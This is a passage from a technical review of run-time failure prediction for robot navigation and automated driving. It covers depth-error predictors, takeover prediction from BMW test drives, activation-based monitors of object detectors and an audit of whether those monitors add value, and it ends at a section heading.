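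The system uses networks to predict failures in two stages. The first is a patch predictor like IVOA's, trained on labels from a depth camera, which marks patches where it predicts a depth error. The second stage receives only those patches and estimates whether they will cause a navigation failure. It has two networks, one that processes all the marked patches together and one that processes them individually. A prediction counts only if the second network attributes the failure to at least one patch. This should reduce false alarms, but it gives the system more ways to miss a failure. For example, the second stage cannot flag a patch that the first stage left unmarked.

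The researchers used two stages because navigation failures are rare and hard to collect, while a depth camera can label many depth errors. For comparison, they trained a single network to predict navigation failures directly from images. The two approaches did about equally well in the training environment, but the two-stage system did much better in a new one. The depth camera helps partly by supplying enough examples for the predictor to learn what causes depth errors in general, not just what the training site looks like.

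In a simulated environment it had not seen, the system predicted each type of failure correctly more than 70% of the time. Most of its mistakes occurred when the cause of the failure looked significantly different from anything in the training data.

The researchers then compared the planner with one that only counts past failures on each connection. The failure counts are calculated from the reported share of failures that each planner avoided.

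| Test | Tasks | Tasks completed, predicting from images | Tasks completed, counting past failures | Failures, predicting from images | Failures, counting past failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real robot, maze | 11 | 100% | 73% | 0 | 4 |
| Real robot, whole floor of a building | 20 | 100% | 80% | 0 | 4 |
| Simulation | 100 | 97% | 83% | 3 | 17 |

The planner avoided 75 of 78 potential failures in simulation, far more than the roughly 70% expected from the predictor alone. This is probably because the robot usually sees a hazard in several images and remembers where it failed before. The real-robot tests are encouraging but small, with eight potential failures in the maze and nine on the building floor.

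### Predicting failure from memory of the place

A planner that counts past failures learns about a place only after failing there. At Oxford, Gurău, Tong and Posner (2016) took a related approach to perception. They introduced "performance records", which store estimates of how well perception has worked at each place on a robot's route. The robot offers to drive itself only where it is extremely confident and otherwise hands control to a person. Gurău, Rao and colleagues (2017) extended the work in *Learn from experience*. According to the survey *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception* (2021), their method uses the robot's earlier visits to a location to predict how well a pedestrian detector will perform there, and it grants or denies autonomy accordingly. The method also uses current sensor data.

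A record of where perception failed before and a camera-based predictor probably miss different failures. If a detector often misses pedestrians at one bus shelter for a reason that leaves no obvious trace in the image, the record would flag the shelter, but the camera-based predictor might not. The record has no entries for a place the robot hasn't visited, and it wouldn't include a puddle that appeared overnight. The camera-based predictor can recognise the puddle anywhere if it has learned that puddles cause errors.

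The competence-aware planner uses both kinds of evidence. If its networks overlook a hazard and the robot fails there, the planner raises its failure estimate for that connection. The robot may therefore fail there once or a few times, whereas a robot whose planner kept no record of past failures would keep failing there indefinitely. A few failures are acceptable for a robot that gets stuck in a corridor, but less acceptable for a car.

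### Errors as a function of the sensor data

The 2023 paper gives the general theory behind these systems. Write *F* for the monitored component, *z* for the sensor data it reads and *x* for the true state of the world, such as the distance to a wall. The component's estimate is

*F*(*z*) = *x* + *e*, where *e* follows a distribution φ(*z*)

The error *e* is random, with a distribution φ(*z*) that depends on the input *z*. The distribution may be narrow for a textured wall in good light and wide for a wet floor. A failure predictor approximates φ(*z*) from *z*. Training minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the predicted error distribution is from the observed one. In practice, IVOA simplifies this by predicting four classes, and IV-SLAM by predicting only the size of the error.

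Training needs samples of *e*, but *x* is unknown outside a simulator. Rabiee and Biswas propose two ways to get samples without human labels. The first, consistency across sensors, uses a depth camera or lidar that is accurate enough to stand in for the truth. The difference between its estimate and the component's is a sample of the error. In a fleet, only a few robots need to carry the expensive sensor, and the others can use the trained predictor.

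The second is consistency over time. After driving past a landmark, a robot can estimate the landmark's position better than it could at first, because it has seen the landmark from more angles. The software can use the later estimate to calculate what the robot should have seen earlier, and treat any difference from what it did see as an error. In principle, this needs no second sensor, although IV-SLAM used lidar to check which frames to trust.

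Either way, if a developer retrains the component, its errors change and the predictor needs retraining too. Rabiee and Biswas expect small updates to change the errors only slightly, so that brief additional training is enough.

### When the reference is wrong

Both methods assume that the reference is close to the truth. Suppose instead that it has its own error *r*. The label is then

(*x* + *e*) − (*x* + *r*) = *e* − *r*

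and its variance is Var(*e*) + Var(*r*) − 2 Cov(*e*, *r*). If the two errors are unrelated, the reference merely adds noise. With a standard deviation of 0.5 m for the component and 0.1 m for the reference, the labels have a standard deviation of 0.51 m, which hardly matters.

Errors shared by both sensors are worse, because the labels miss them. Suppose a glass door stands 2 m ahead, and both the stereo cameras and the depth camera measure the distance to a wall behind it, at 5 m. Both are wrong by 3 m, but their readings agree, so the example is labeled a success. The predictor inherits this blind spot, as the drone's predictor could inherit one from its stereo pair. The most important quality in a reference sensor is therefore that it rarely fails at the same time as the component.

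For robots without a better sensor, the 2023 paper suggests that a slow algorithm could process the same camera images offline and serve as the reference. It would probably be more accurate than the real-time component, but darkness or glass could easily mislead both because they use the same images. A lidar is a safer reference because it measures distance in a different way.

A test on held-out recordings won't reveal errors that the camera shares with the second sensor if that sensor also supplies the correct answers for the test. IVOA's figures have this limitation, and they also leave out conditions in which the sensor doesn't work. Sunlight disturbs the Kinect, so Rabiee and Biswas could collect outdoor data only when there was little sun. As a result, neither the training data nor the test included the failures that strong sunlight causes outdoors. Rabiee and Biswas used simulated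 data to check IV-SLAM's predictions about individual points because simulation provides the true distances.

### A learned component with a learned monitor

The components so far were geometric algorithms, which fail for different reasons than neural networks do. In the 2023 paper, Rabiee and Biswas also monitored GA-Net, a neural network that estimates depth from a pair of images. They trained it in a simulated city and tested it on new drives through the same city and through a residential neighbourhood that neither GA-Net nor the monitoring network had seen. A pixel counted as a failure if its estimated depth was wrong by more than 1 m.

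They compared the predictor with an ensemble of three copies of GA-Net, which were trained from different starting points and process the same images. The ensemble reports high uncertainty where the copies disagree. They averaged precision and recall over failures and successes, so a method that flags almost nothing can still have a recall of 0.5. The reported scores imply the rates below.

| | City: detection rate | City: false alarm rate | Neighbourhood: detection rate | Neighbourhood: false alarm rate |
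|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure predictor | 80% | 5.5% | 74% | 11% |
| Ensemble of three | 74% | 4% | 72% | 6% |

The predictor catches more failures than the ensemble in both places, but it also raises more false alarms. Since each method has its own threshold, this doesn't show that either is better. The predictor is much faster, taking 17 milliseconds per input against 245, because the ensemble has to repeat the whole depth calculation.

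Moving to the neighbourhood affected the predictor more than the ensemble. The predictor's false alarm rate doubled and its detection rate fell by six percentage points. GA-Net's own failures rose from about 2.5% of pixels to 4.7%. Multiplying each failure rate by the share of failures missed gives missed failures on 0.5% of pixels in the city and 1.2% in the neighbourhood. Most of the increase comes from GA-Net failing more often, and the rest from the predictor missing a larger share. The unfamiliar place was a common cause of both networks getting worse.

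Averaging three separately trained predictors helped a little. In the neighbourhood, it raised the detection rate from 74% to about 79%, but it also raised the false alarm rate from 11% to about 13%.

Rabiee and Biswas acknowledge that a learned monitor might make the same errors as a learned component that reads the same images. They answer, much as Daftry and colleagues did, that recognising a difficult input is easier than processing it correctly. They add that the monitor is meant to predict errors that more training data would not remove. This answer works well for darkness and blur, but it doesn't cover errors caused by unfamiliar objects, which more data would remove and which a monitor trained on the same roads may not recognise either. Rabiee and Biswas also trained GA-Net and the predictor on the same part of the city data, so the predictor's labels probably contained too few failures.

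### What the camera cannot show

The trained predictor can only anticipate failures whose causes are visible in its input. IVOA's predictor reads only the left camera's image, while the stereo detector needs images from both cameras. If dirt covers part of the right lens, the stereo matching suffers but the left image looks normal. More training data wouldn't solve this. The depth camera would correctly label the affected patches as failures, but nothing in the left image would distinguish them from patches where the detector succeeds. The predictor could learn at most that any patch has some chance of failing. Giving it both images would help with the dirty lens, but to detect a hazard that neither camera picks up, the robot needs a monitor with its own sensor at run time.

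## Predicting when a safety driver will take over

A monitor can also treat the whole driving system as a black box and predict when it will fail, whichever algorithm is at fault. Companies that test automated cars on public roads usually put a safety driver behind the wheel, who takes control when the car can't handle a situation. Engineers call this a takeover or a disengagement. The system presumably failed at each takeover, so a test fleet produces failure labels without annotators or a second sensor. Researchers at the Technical University of Munich (TUM) and BMW trained predictors on such labels. Two years earlier, Hecker and colleagues had predicted failures of a whole driving model from recordings of ordinary human driving.

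### How hard a scene is for a driving model

Hecker and colleagues call their measure *scene drivability*, meaning how easy a scene is for a particular automated car. The same junction can be easy for one driving model and hard for another. Write *A* and *S* for the human driver's steering angle and speed, and *A′* and *S′* for the values the model predicts. The model fails at a given moment if

|*A* − *A′*| ≥ *T*ₐ or |*S* − *S′*| ≥ *T*ₛ

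where *T*ₐ and *T*ₛ are the largest deviations the researchers tolerate. A scene is "hazardous" if the model fails now or at any point in the next two seconds, checked every quarter of a second, and "safe" otherwise. The label looks ahead so that the driver gets some warning.

The driving model runs video frames through an image network. Recurrent networks, which keep a memory of earlier inputs, then process the image features together with past speeds and steering angles. On Swiss roads, the model's steering was off by 3.66 degrees on average. The failure predictor has the same architecture but outputs "safe" or "hazardous".

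Hecker and colleagues give no formula for their percentage gain in safety over regular handovers. It presumably compares how many failures remain, because it can't be the increase in failures avoided. Regular handovers for 40% of the time would avoid about 40% of failures, and the reported gain of 350% on top of that would exceed 100%. The detection rates below assume this reading.

| Share of time the human drives | Failure: 5° or 2 km/h | Failure: 7° or 3 km/h | Failure: 10° or 5 km/h |
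|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16% | 27% | 41% |
| 25% | 37% | 54% | 70% |
| 40% | 56% | 72% | 87% |

The predictor is useful, but even under the loosest definition it misses 30% of failures when the human drives a quarter of the time. The strictest definition counts all the failures that the loosest one does, and more. Its figures may be low partly because failures are more common under it. If half of all scenes were failures, even a perfect predictor that handed a quarter of scenes to the human would catch only half of the failures.

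The labels also count some harmless differences as failures. The driving model failed most often at intersections, partly because it had no information about the route. If the driver turned left when the model predicted going straight, that counts as a failure, although both choices may have been safe. The predictor therefore learns partly to recognise places where a driver has a choice. Because the model never controlled the car, the recordings can't show which of its errors would have been dangerous.

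### Learning from recorded takeovers

Takeovers happen while the automated system is driving, so they avoid that last problem. In *Introspective Black Box Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, Kuhn, Hofbauer and colleagues (2020) used three months of recordings from BMW research vehicles, since no public recordings of takeovers existed. Their model predicted takeovers up to seven seconds ahead with more than 80% accuracy. Its inputs were the vehicle's state, such as its speed, and the number of objects the car had detected.

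The same group added camera images in *Introspective Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving Using Late Fusion* (2022). On 14 hours of driving, the combined predictor was more than 85% accurate seven seconds ahead, with a false alarm rate of 20%. According to TUM's press release *AI recognizes potentially critical traffic situations seven seconds in advance*, the data contained around 2,500 takeovers. For *Trajectory-Based Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (2021), the group collected more than 2,600 takeovers from over six months of test drives and used the car's planned paths as input. They report an improvement of more than 3% over earlier methods that use similarly compact data.

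Kuhn's doctoral thesis, *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Systems* (2022), describes the method in detail and combines all three sources of information. He extracted the ten seconds before each of 2,624 takeovers and an equal number of ten-second clips from successful driving. Ten times a second, three predictors each processed the latest three seconds of data.

- The state predictor reads speed, steering angle, forward and sideways acceleration, and how fast the car is turning.
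- The camera predictor reads the differences between frames taken one second apart, in which moving objects stand out. It is a standard image classifier, pretrained on ordinary photographs.
- The path predictor reads the routes that the car planned for the next three seconds. In one clip, the car repeatedly planned a lane change to the left without making it, then gave up, and the driver took over.

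The combined predictor averages the three risk scores and smooths the result over time.

| Predictor | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle state | 78.8% | 0.852 |
| Planned paths | 79.6% | 0.872 |
| Camera | 85.1% | 0.915 |
| State and camera | 88.2% | 0.953 |
| All three | 89.1% | 0.956 |

The combined predictor caught over 86% of takeovers seven seconds in advance, with a false alarm rate below 15%. Because averaging helped, the three predictors' errors must differ to some extent. For example, the state predictor often went wrong when the car was turning left. Kuhn doesn't report how often all three missed the same takeover.

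Predictors that use the car's state or its planned paths share a weakness, because both inputs reflect how the car perceives the road. If its perception misses a pedestrian and the planner has no other reason to react, the car plans a smooth path and drives it at a steady speed, so neither input shows anything unusual. These predictors work best when the car hesitates, but the most dangerous perception errors may cause no hesitation. The camera predictor could in principle recognise the scene as risky, but it uses the same front camera as the car.

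Kuhn also tested a disagreement monitor modelled on one that Fridman and colleagues had built for Tesla's Autopilot. A second network predicted the steering angle from video, and the risk score was the difference between that prediction and the car's actual steering. Their monitor had predicted Autopilot takeovers five seconds ahead with 90% accuracy, but Kuhn's version had an AUROC of only 0.578 on the BMW data, barely better than chance. One likely reason is that Kuhn trained the second network on steering angles from clips of successful automated driving, so it learned to copy the system it was supposed to check. A monitor that only compares steering will also miss takeovers in which the car should have braked.

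### From balanced clips to the road

An earlier experiment by Kuhn had 2,549 takeovers, and twice that number of ten-second clips comes to 14 hours. Half of the 14 hours therefore consists of the last ten seconds before a takeover, so takeovers are far more common in this data than on the road.

If a safety driver takes over once an hour, the thesis's rates imply that the alarm is on for about six of the seven seconds before the takeover and about 15% of the rest of the hour, or nine minutes. Only about 1% of the alarm time would fall in those seven seconds. A passenger would soon learn to ignore such an alarm, although a car could still use it to slow down slightly. Accuracy is an even worse guide than these rates, because a predictor that never raised an alarm would be right more than 99% of the time.

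The real false alarm rate could well be higher. Kuhn drew the successful clips from recordings without takeovers. If that means entire drives, the predictor had to distinguish drives with takeovers from drives without them, which is easier than distinguishing the last ten seconds before a takeover from the five minutes before that. He also doesn't mention separating training and test clips by place. All the drives were around Munich, and in one example the camera predictors focused on a construction crane. If several takeovers happened at the same building site, a predictor could do well in the test by recognising the site, which would be useful there but less so in another city.

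Seven seconds was the longest warning time the study could test, because the clips are ten seconds long and the predictor needs three seconds of data before its first prediction. At 50 km/h, the car covers 97 metres in seven seconds. The combined predictor was almost as good seven seconds before the takeover as just before it, which suggests that it largely recognises difficult surroundings, such as a busy junction, rather than the event that makes the driver intervene. Recognising such surroundings is still useful, but a sudden event, such as a pedestrian stepping into the road, may give no sign seven seconds earlier. Even seven seconds may be short for a driver who has stopped paying attention, because Kuhn cites research in which drivers needed up to 40 seconds to regain control.

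Cars slow down before a typical takeover, and the state predictor seems to have learned to associate low speed with takeovers. On average, cars were going more than 50% faster in the takeovers it missed than in those it caught. It therefore tends to give no warning when a collision would do the most harm.

### What a takeover records

A driver may take over because the car is about to hit something or only because the situation feels uncomfortable, so a takeover doesn't always mean the car failed. Kuhn acknowledges that not every takeover prevented a crash, but he counts all of them as failures. A predictor trained on these labels learns where drivers get nervous as well as where the car goes wrong. Where drivers are only being cautious, the main drawback is unnecessary alarms.

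Researchers can remove some of these labels. *DRARL* (2025), a method for improving a driving policy with data from its takeovers, first works out why the driver intervened. For each nearby road user, it samples 1,000 possible futures and checks whether the model gave almost no probability to what the road user actually did. In one example, a pedestrian who was expected to give way sped up instead. In a test on casual disengagements, which are not failures of the driving policy, the method correctly identified 2,221 of 2,400 frames. A filter like this could make takeover labels cleaner, but it can't add failures that no driver reacted to.

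Kuhn's data also mixes takeovers that the driver initiated with ones in which the car's own safety checks handed back control, for example because another vehicle was too close. For the automatic takeovers, the predictor only gives an earlier warning of an alarm that would have sounded anyway. If 70 of 100 takeovers were automatic, and the predictor caught 66 of those and 20 of the 30 that the driver initiated, its overall detection rate would be 86%, but it would miss a third of the failures that the car's safety checks didn't detect. Kuhn doesn't report the two rates separately, though he recommends studying the driver's interventions on their own because they are more critical for safety.

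Errors that nobody notices are the most serious problem with the labels. The safety driver watches the road, not the detector's list of objects. If the detector misses a cyclist and the car happens to pass at a safe distance, the clip counts as a success. The next time, the cyclist might be in the car's path. A driver who is looking elsewhere, or who can't see the cyclist in the dark, also produces a "success". Suppose drivers react to 80% of dangerous errors, and that the other 20% look like ordinary driving to the predictor. With a detection rate of 86% on takeovers and a false alarm rate of 15%, the predictor catches

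0.80 × 0.86 + 0.20 × 0.15 = 0.72

or 72% of the dangerous errors. A test on recorded takeovers would still show 86%. Combining more predictors wouldn't fix this, since all three of Kuhn's learned from the same drivers.

A driver is nevertheless a fairly independent reference, because people and neural networks make different mistakes. A driver will easily spot many errors that a second network trained on similar images would repeat. The predictor is therefore more likely to learn the driver's mistakes than the network's. Drivers and networks can both fail in darkness and glare, because eyes and cameras need visible light.

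Better automation may make takeover labels worse. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) warns that improvements to a car's learned functions probably reduce drivers' ability to intervene when they should. Hecker and colleagues similarly note that drivers who rarely have to act get bored and find it harder to stay attentive. A system that fails once a month also gives the predictor few examples to learn from. Hecker and colleagues' own labels avoid the attention problem because the human was driving the whole time, but they also include every harmless deviation.

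### What the black-box design gains and loses

Because the predictor reads only signals that nearly every automated car produces, engineers can use the same design on a car with different software. Eckehard Steinbach, who led the TUM group, said in the press release, "we completely ignore what the car thinks". The design can also catch failures between components that a monitor of the detector alone would miss, such as a planner reacting badly to a correct list of objects.

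The design still works when the architecture changes, but a trained predictor may need retraining, as the ground robots' predictors did. For this method, the new examples come only from further takeovers, and Kuhn names the need for months of test drives as a limitation. The recordings came from prototypes whose software may well have changed during those months, so some labels could describe failures that BMW had already fixed. A large fleet makes it easier to collect enough examples because every car can contribute takeovers to the same training set.

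The main drawback is that an alarm doesn't identify the component at fault. If the camera is dazzled, the car should rely more on lidar, but if the planner can't handle a junction, changing sensors won't help. Hecker and colleagues note that a warning without a reason can also confuse the driver. Kuhn's combined predictor partly addresses this by showing whether the camera, the state or the planned path contributed most to the alarm. However, a high score from the camera predictor could mean either a perception error or just a crowded street.

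In another experiment, Kuhn trained separate models to predict how well an object detector would do with the camera alone and with the lidar alone, then gave the sensor with the better prediction more weight in a detector that uses both. This improved the overlap between predicted and true boxes by about 4%, and by up to 17% on the inputs with the worst predictions. The weighting sometimes made small objects such as bicycles harder to detect, because the lidar was better overall and received more weight even where the camera was better.

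## Monitors that read a network's activations, and whether they need to

The takeover predictors worked without access to the inside of the car's software. Other researchers have built monitors that read the activations of the network they monitor, usually an object detector. A detector that is about to miss a pedestrian may respond unusually to the image in its early steps, well before it outputs a list of boxes without the pedestrian, and a classifier with access to those steps could learn to recognise this. These monitors do predict failures, but until an audit in September 2026, researchers gave little attention to whether they do so better than monitors that read only the component's outputs.

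### Three numbers per channel

Rahman and colleagues monitored a frozen Faster R-CNN detector. Its *backbone* is the part that converts an image into activations, which later parts search for objects. The backbone's last layer outputs a set of *channels*. Each channel is a grid of numbers showing how strongly the network responded to one learned pattern at each position in the image. Rahman and colleagues reduced each grid, with *W* × *H* values *f*(*x*, *y*), to three numbers:

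mean = Σ *f*(*x*, *y*) / (*W* × *H*)

maximum = the largest *f*(*x*, *y*)

standard deviation = the spread of the values around the mean

The mean alone cannot distinguish a strong response in one place from a faint response everywhere. If one cell of a 10 by 10 grid holds a 5 and the others hold 0, the mean is 0.05, the maximum is 5 and the standard deviation is about 0.5. If every cell holds 0.05, the mean is the same, but the maximum is 0.05 and the standard deviation is 0. None of the three shows where in the image the response occurred. A backbone with 2,048 channels gives 6,144 numbers per frame, which a small classifier turns into a probability of failure.

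The researchers used two public sets of driving images, KITTI from Karlsruhe and Berkeley Deep Drive (BDD) from various parts of the United States. For each set, they trained the detector on 60% of the images, collected failure labels on another 20% and tested the monitor on the rest. They tried backbones with 18 and 50 layers. The table gives the AUROC for four monitor inputs.

| Monitor input | KITTI, small | KITTI, large | BDD, small | BDD, large |
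|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of confident boxes | 0.128 | 0.110 | 0.368 | 0.363 |
| Mean confidence of those boxes | 0.320 | 0.358 | 0.653 | 0.665 |
| Channel means | 0.876 | 0.822 | 0.800 | 0.777 |
| Channel means, maxima and standard deviations | 0.902 | 0.846 | 0.820 | 0.795 |

As reported, the activations predict failure far better than the two scores from the detector's output. But the box count's AUROC of 0.110 means that it ranks frames mostly in the wrong order, and reversing it gives 0.890, which is higher than the activations achieve in the same column. Rahman and colleagues expected crowded scenes to be hard, so they apparently treated many boxes as a sign of failure, but on KITTI, frames with few confident boxes evidently failed more often. A classifier trained on the count would have learned the right direction. On BDD the reversed count reaches only about 0.63, so there the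 activations carry more information than the count.

Rahman and colleagues then trained the detector and monitor on one dataset and tested both on the other. With the larger backbone and training on BDD, the detector's mean average precision fell from 0.499 on BDD to 0.259 on KITTI, and the monitor's AUROC fell from 0.795 to 0.587. When both were trained on KITTI and tested on BDD, the detector's mean average precision also halved, but the monitor's AUROC only fell from 0.846 to 0.825.

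They also report that the monitor trained on BDD warned about 81% of the failures on KITTI, compared with 52% on BDD, and conclude that monitors become more useful in unfamiliar places. They don't give false alarm rates. A monitor with an AUROC of 0.587 that catches 81% of failures must raise an alarm on at least 64% of the good frames, assuming its ROC curve has the usual concave shape. The higher detection rate therefore comes mostly from more frequent alarms.

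A single frame's precision can jump when one object enters or leaves the picture, which causes needless alarms. A follow-up, *Online Monitoring of Object Detection Performance During Deployment* (2020), predicts the average precision over a sliding window of frames, which changes more slowly.

### Keeping the grid

Hakan Yekta Yatbaz and colleagues at the University of Warwick gave their classifier the whole grid for each channel, so it could use the position of a response as well as its strength. Because they suspected that weak responses mislead the monitor, they set every value below a chosen percentile to zero, a technique borrowed from research on recognising unfamiliar images. A cutoff at the 75th percentile keeps only the strongest quarter of the values. Their paper, *Introspection of 2D Object Detection Using Processed Neural Activation Patterns*, reports that this pruning reduced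 missed errors on BDD by 14%.

*Run-time Introspection of 2D Object Detection in Automated Driving Systems* (Yatbaz, Dianati and colleagues, 2024) reports the fuller test, which compared pruned grids with the pooled numbers of Rahman and colleagues on three detectors and both datasets. A frame counted as a failure if its mean average precision was below 0.5.

| Detector and dataset | Pooled: AUROC | Pooled: failures missed | Pruned grid: AUROC | Pruned grid: failures missed |
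|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS, BDD | 0.837 | 20% | 0.810 | 11% |
| Faster R-CNN, BDD | 0.825 | 35% | 0.768 | 17% |
| YOLOv8, BDD | 0.769 | 32% | 0.818 | 33% |
| FCOS, KITTI | 0.832 | 32% | 0.841 | 49% |
| Faster R-CNN, KITTI | 0.840 | 43% | 0.830 | 36% |
| YOLOv8, KITTI | 0.901 | 21% | 0.920 | 8% |

Each method has the higher AUROC in three of the six cases. Yatbaz and colleagues emphasise that pruning roughly halved the missed failures for the first two detectors on BDD, but they give no false alarm rates, and the pruned grid ranked frames worse in both cases. Across five pruning levels with FCOS on BDD, the share of missed failures ranged from 11% to 35%, while the AUROC ranged only from 0.797 to 0.810. This suggests that much of the difference in missed failures comes from where each trained monitor's threshold happened to fall. The researchers also seem to have picked the pruning level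 on their test images, because the figures for the chosen level are identical to those in the final comparison.

The definition of failure mattered more than the method. For YOLOv8 on KITTI, moving the cut-off for an acceptable frame from 0.4 to 0.7 lowered the AUROC from 0.950 to 0.638.

Pruning didn't help when the dataset changed. Across six transfers between KITTI and BDD, monitors reading pruned grids had AUROCs of 0.43 to 0.64, and those reading pooled numbers had 0.53 to 0.67. Several monitors missed no failures on the new dataset only because they raised an alarm on almost every frame. Rahman and colleagues obtained much higher AUROCs with pooled numbers, 0.825 and 0.856, when moving from KITTI to BDD. Part of the gap may come from the two groups' different object classes and failure thresholds, but a monitor is hard to rely on in a new city if its transfer depends on such choices.

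Using the whole grid is also slow. Preparing it took about 75 milliseconds per frame, compared with 8 for the pooled numbers, and the classifier took another 3 milliseconds on a graphics processor. At ten frames per second, a car has 100 milliseconds to do all its processing for each frame.

### Earlier layers for lidar

Most of the space around a car is empty, so a lidar scan leaves most of the detector's grid blank. Well under 1% of the activations are above zero, and pruning the weakest ones changes nothing. In *Run-time Monitoring of 3D Object Detection in Automated Driving Systems*, the Warwick group (Yatbaz, Dianati and colleagues, 2024) therefore looked at earlier layers, suspecting that the last layer had already lost the detail that shows a miss. They also changed the label, so that a frame counted as a failure if the detector missed any annotated object.

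They compared reading the detector at the encoded scan that enters the backbone, at a middle layer and at the last layer. The times were measured on KITTI with an ordinary processor.

| What the monitor reads | AUROC, PointPillars on KITTI | AUROC, CenterPoint on nuScenes | Time per frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoded scan | 0.842 | 0.920 | 54 ms |
| Middle layer | 0.837 | 0.933 | 9 ms |
| Last layer | 0.804 | 0.892 | 5 ms |
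| All three combined | 0.831 | 0.929 | 5 ms |
| Pooled numbers, last layer | 0.600 | 0.732 | not reported |

Monitors that read the earlier layers performed best on both datasets. The encoded scan takes longer to process because its grid is finer, and the combined version avoids this by shrinking the finer grids first. The monitor that reads pooled numbers had been competitive on camera detectors but did badly here. On KITTI it caught 94% of the failures but raised an alarm on 85% of the good frames.

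### More layers and more frames

Keser and Knoll's LFA returns to cameras and pooled activations, but it uses all four layers of the backbone. It reduces each layer to a vector of channel means, converts the four vectors to a common length and weights them with a small attention network. For Faster R-CNN, the AUROC was 0.842 on KITTI and 0.716 on BDD, against 0.793 and 0.697 for a monitor that reads only the last layer. Replacing the attention network with a plain average of the layers still gave an AUROC of 0.820 on KITTI, so roughly half of the gain there comes from including more layers. LFA has 1.8 million parameters, about a sixth as many as the Warwick group's classifier.

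It gave the first layer almost no weight on either dataset. This differs from the lidar result, where the encoded scan was among the best inputs. Unlike a lidar scan, a camera image fills its whole grid, and the first layer mostly responds to edges and colours, which may be poor predictors of whether the detector will find a cyclist.

Keser and Knoll describe one of the baselines compared with LFA as reading only the detector's confidence scores, and it came within two points of LFA in one case. But they label it "SF" and attribute it to Rahman and colleagues, whose method pooled activations, and the Warwick group uses "SF" for those pooled activations. The baseline may therefore have read activations, in which case its result is not evidence that a monitor can learn as much from confidence scores as from activations.

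TRIM, which Yatbaz and colleagues published in October 2026, uses activations from several frames. For each frame, it computes five numbers per channel (the mean, the standard deviation, the maximum and the 5th and 95th percentiles) from the first two blocks of a CenterPoint lidar detector, or 1,920 numbers in total. A small network then processes four frames covering 1.5 seconds, on the theory that a pedestrian gradually disappearing behind a van produces a detectable pattern across frames. Using four frames instead of one raised the AUROC from 0.686 to 0.704 and lowered the false alarm rate needed to catch 95% of failures from 82% to 76%. The small network takes only 0.16 milliseconds on a processor, excluding the time to extract the activations.

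TRIM can also predict errors ahead of time. A version that reads three places in the detector had an AUROC of 0.697 when predicting half a second ahead and 0.668 when predicting two and a half seconds ahead. Yatbaz and colleagues caution that errors tend to persist. A pedestrian the detector misses now will often still be missed half a second later, so the monitor may be detecting a current failure rather than predicting a new one.

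The gain from adding time is small, and it is uncertain how far it would hold on other roads. Yatbaz and colleagues repeated the training with three random seeds, but this doesn't measure how much the result depends on which scenes are in the test. TRIM's AUROC was 0.736 on the validation scenes and 0.704 on the test scenes. They attribute this gap, which is larger than the gain from adding time, to the choice of scenes. The difference between two monitors tested on the same scenes would vary less than this, but they report no interval for it.

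TRIM's 0.704 is also far below the 0.933 from 2024, although both monitors read CenterPoint on nuScenes, a public set of 1,000 short driving scenes. The difference in labels probably explains most of the gap. The 2024 label covered objects all around the car and required a tight fit between boxes, so a busy street almost guaranteed a failure. TRIM's label covers only a corridor ahead of the car and accepts a detection within three metres. A monitor that had mainly learned to recognise busy streets would do well under the 2024 label and worse under TRIM's.

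### Predictive value and added predictive value

Each of these studies shows that activations predict failures, but not that a monitor needs them, because the outputs might predict the same failures. In *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026) distinguish the *predictive value* of activations from their *added predictive value*. Predictive value is how well a monitor does using activations alone. Added predictive value is how much activations improve a monitor that already uses everything available outside the network. Activations can have high predictive value and no added predictive value. Similarly, a person's height in inches predicts weight fairly well, but adds nothing if you already have the height in centimetres.

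Advani and colleagues tested two driving networks. For LaneSegNet, which maps the nearby lanes from seven cameras, they matched each predicted lane to a true lane and counted a frame as a failure if the average distance between matched lanes was more than 0.5 m. For VAD, which uses camera images to plan a path for the next three seconds, they counted a frame as a failure if the planned path was on average more than 2 m from the human driver's path.

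For LaneSegNet, a monitor that read the activations had an AUROC of 0.780, and one that instead read 167 numbers calculated from the predicted lanes had an AUROC of 0.825. Those numbers included the lanes' lengths, curvature and smoothness, the consistency of their widths, their confidence scores and whether two lanes nearly coincided. For VAD, a monitor that read 512 activations from the planning stage had an AUROC of 0.868, and one that instead read 24 numbers had an AUROC of 0.924. Nine of those numbers described the car's state, three gave the driving command (turn left, turn right or go straight) and twelve gave the six points of the planned path.

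The second result depends on giving the competing monitor the car's state, the command and the planned path together. On a slightly different label, which also counted new collisions as failures, the activations scored 0.844. The car's state and the command scored 0.753, the planned path and the command scored 0.815, and all three scored 0.900. Compared with either partial baseline alone, the activations would have looked like the better input.

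By that label, about 31% of frames were failures. The table shows the results when each monitor flags the 20% of frames it rates riskiest, calculated from the reported failure rates among the unflagged frames.

| Monitor for VAD | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | 49% | 7% |
| State, command and path | 57% | 3% |
| All of these | 55% | 4% |

Because only 20% of frames raise an alarm, even a perfect monitor would catch no more than 64% of the failures here.

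### How the paired test works

To measure added predictive value, Advani and colleagues compared two monitors that differ in one respect only.

1. They trained one monitor on the baseline inputs and another on the same inputs plus the activations, with the same training procedure.
2. They scored both on the same test frames and took the difference in AUROC.
3. They drew a new test set at random from the original recordings, with some recordings appearing twice and others not at all, and calculated the difference again. Drawing single frames would make the result look more certain than it is.
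4. For LaneSegNet they repeated this 2,000 times. The middle 95% of the differences forms an interval for the true gain.

Scoring both monitors on the same frames removes most of the sampling variation from the comparison. If a resampled test set contains many difficult junctions, both scores fall and the difference between them stays about the same.

For LaneSegNet, adding the activations changed the AUROC by −0.014 (interval −0.035 to +0.008). Over five training runs, the average change was +0.006 (interval −0.016 to +0.027). Combining the two monitors' output scores instead of their inputs changed the AUROC by +0.007, and this interval also included zero. When the combined monitor discarded the riskiest 20% of frames, the failure rate among the rest fell from 32.86% to 32.78%. For VAD, adding the activations lowered the AUROC from 0.924 to 0.917.

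Advani and colleagues describe this as no "statistically resolved" improvement, but the interval over five runs includes gains of up to 2.7 points. TRIM gained 1.8 points from adding time, and LFA gained 1.9 over the last layer on BDD. The test could therefore have missed an improvement from activations as large as those typically published in this field.

The slightly lower scores are probably a result of learning from limited data. An ideal monitor would ignore inputs that don't help, so extra information couldn't make it worse, but a real one has to learn which of the 536 numbers to ignore and will fit some coincidences in the training data.

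### Circularity, turns and physical errors

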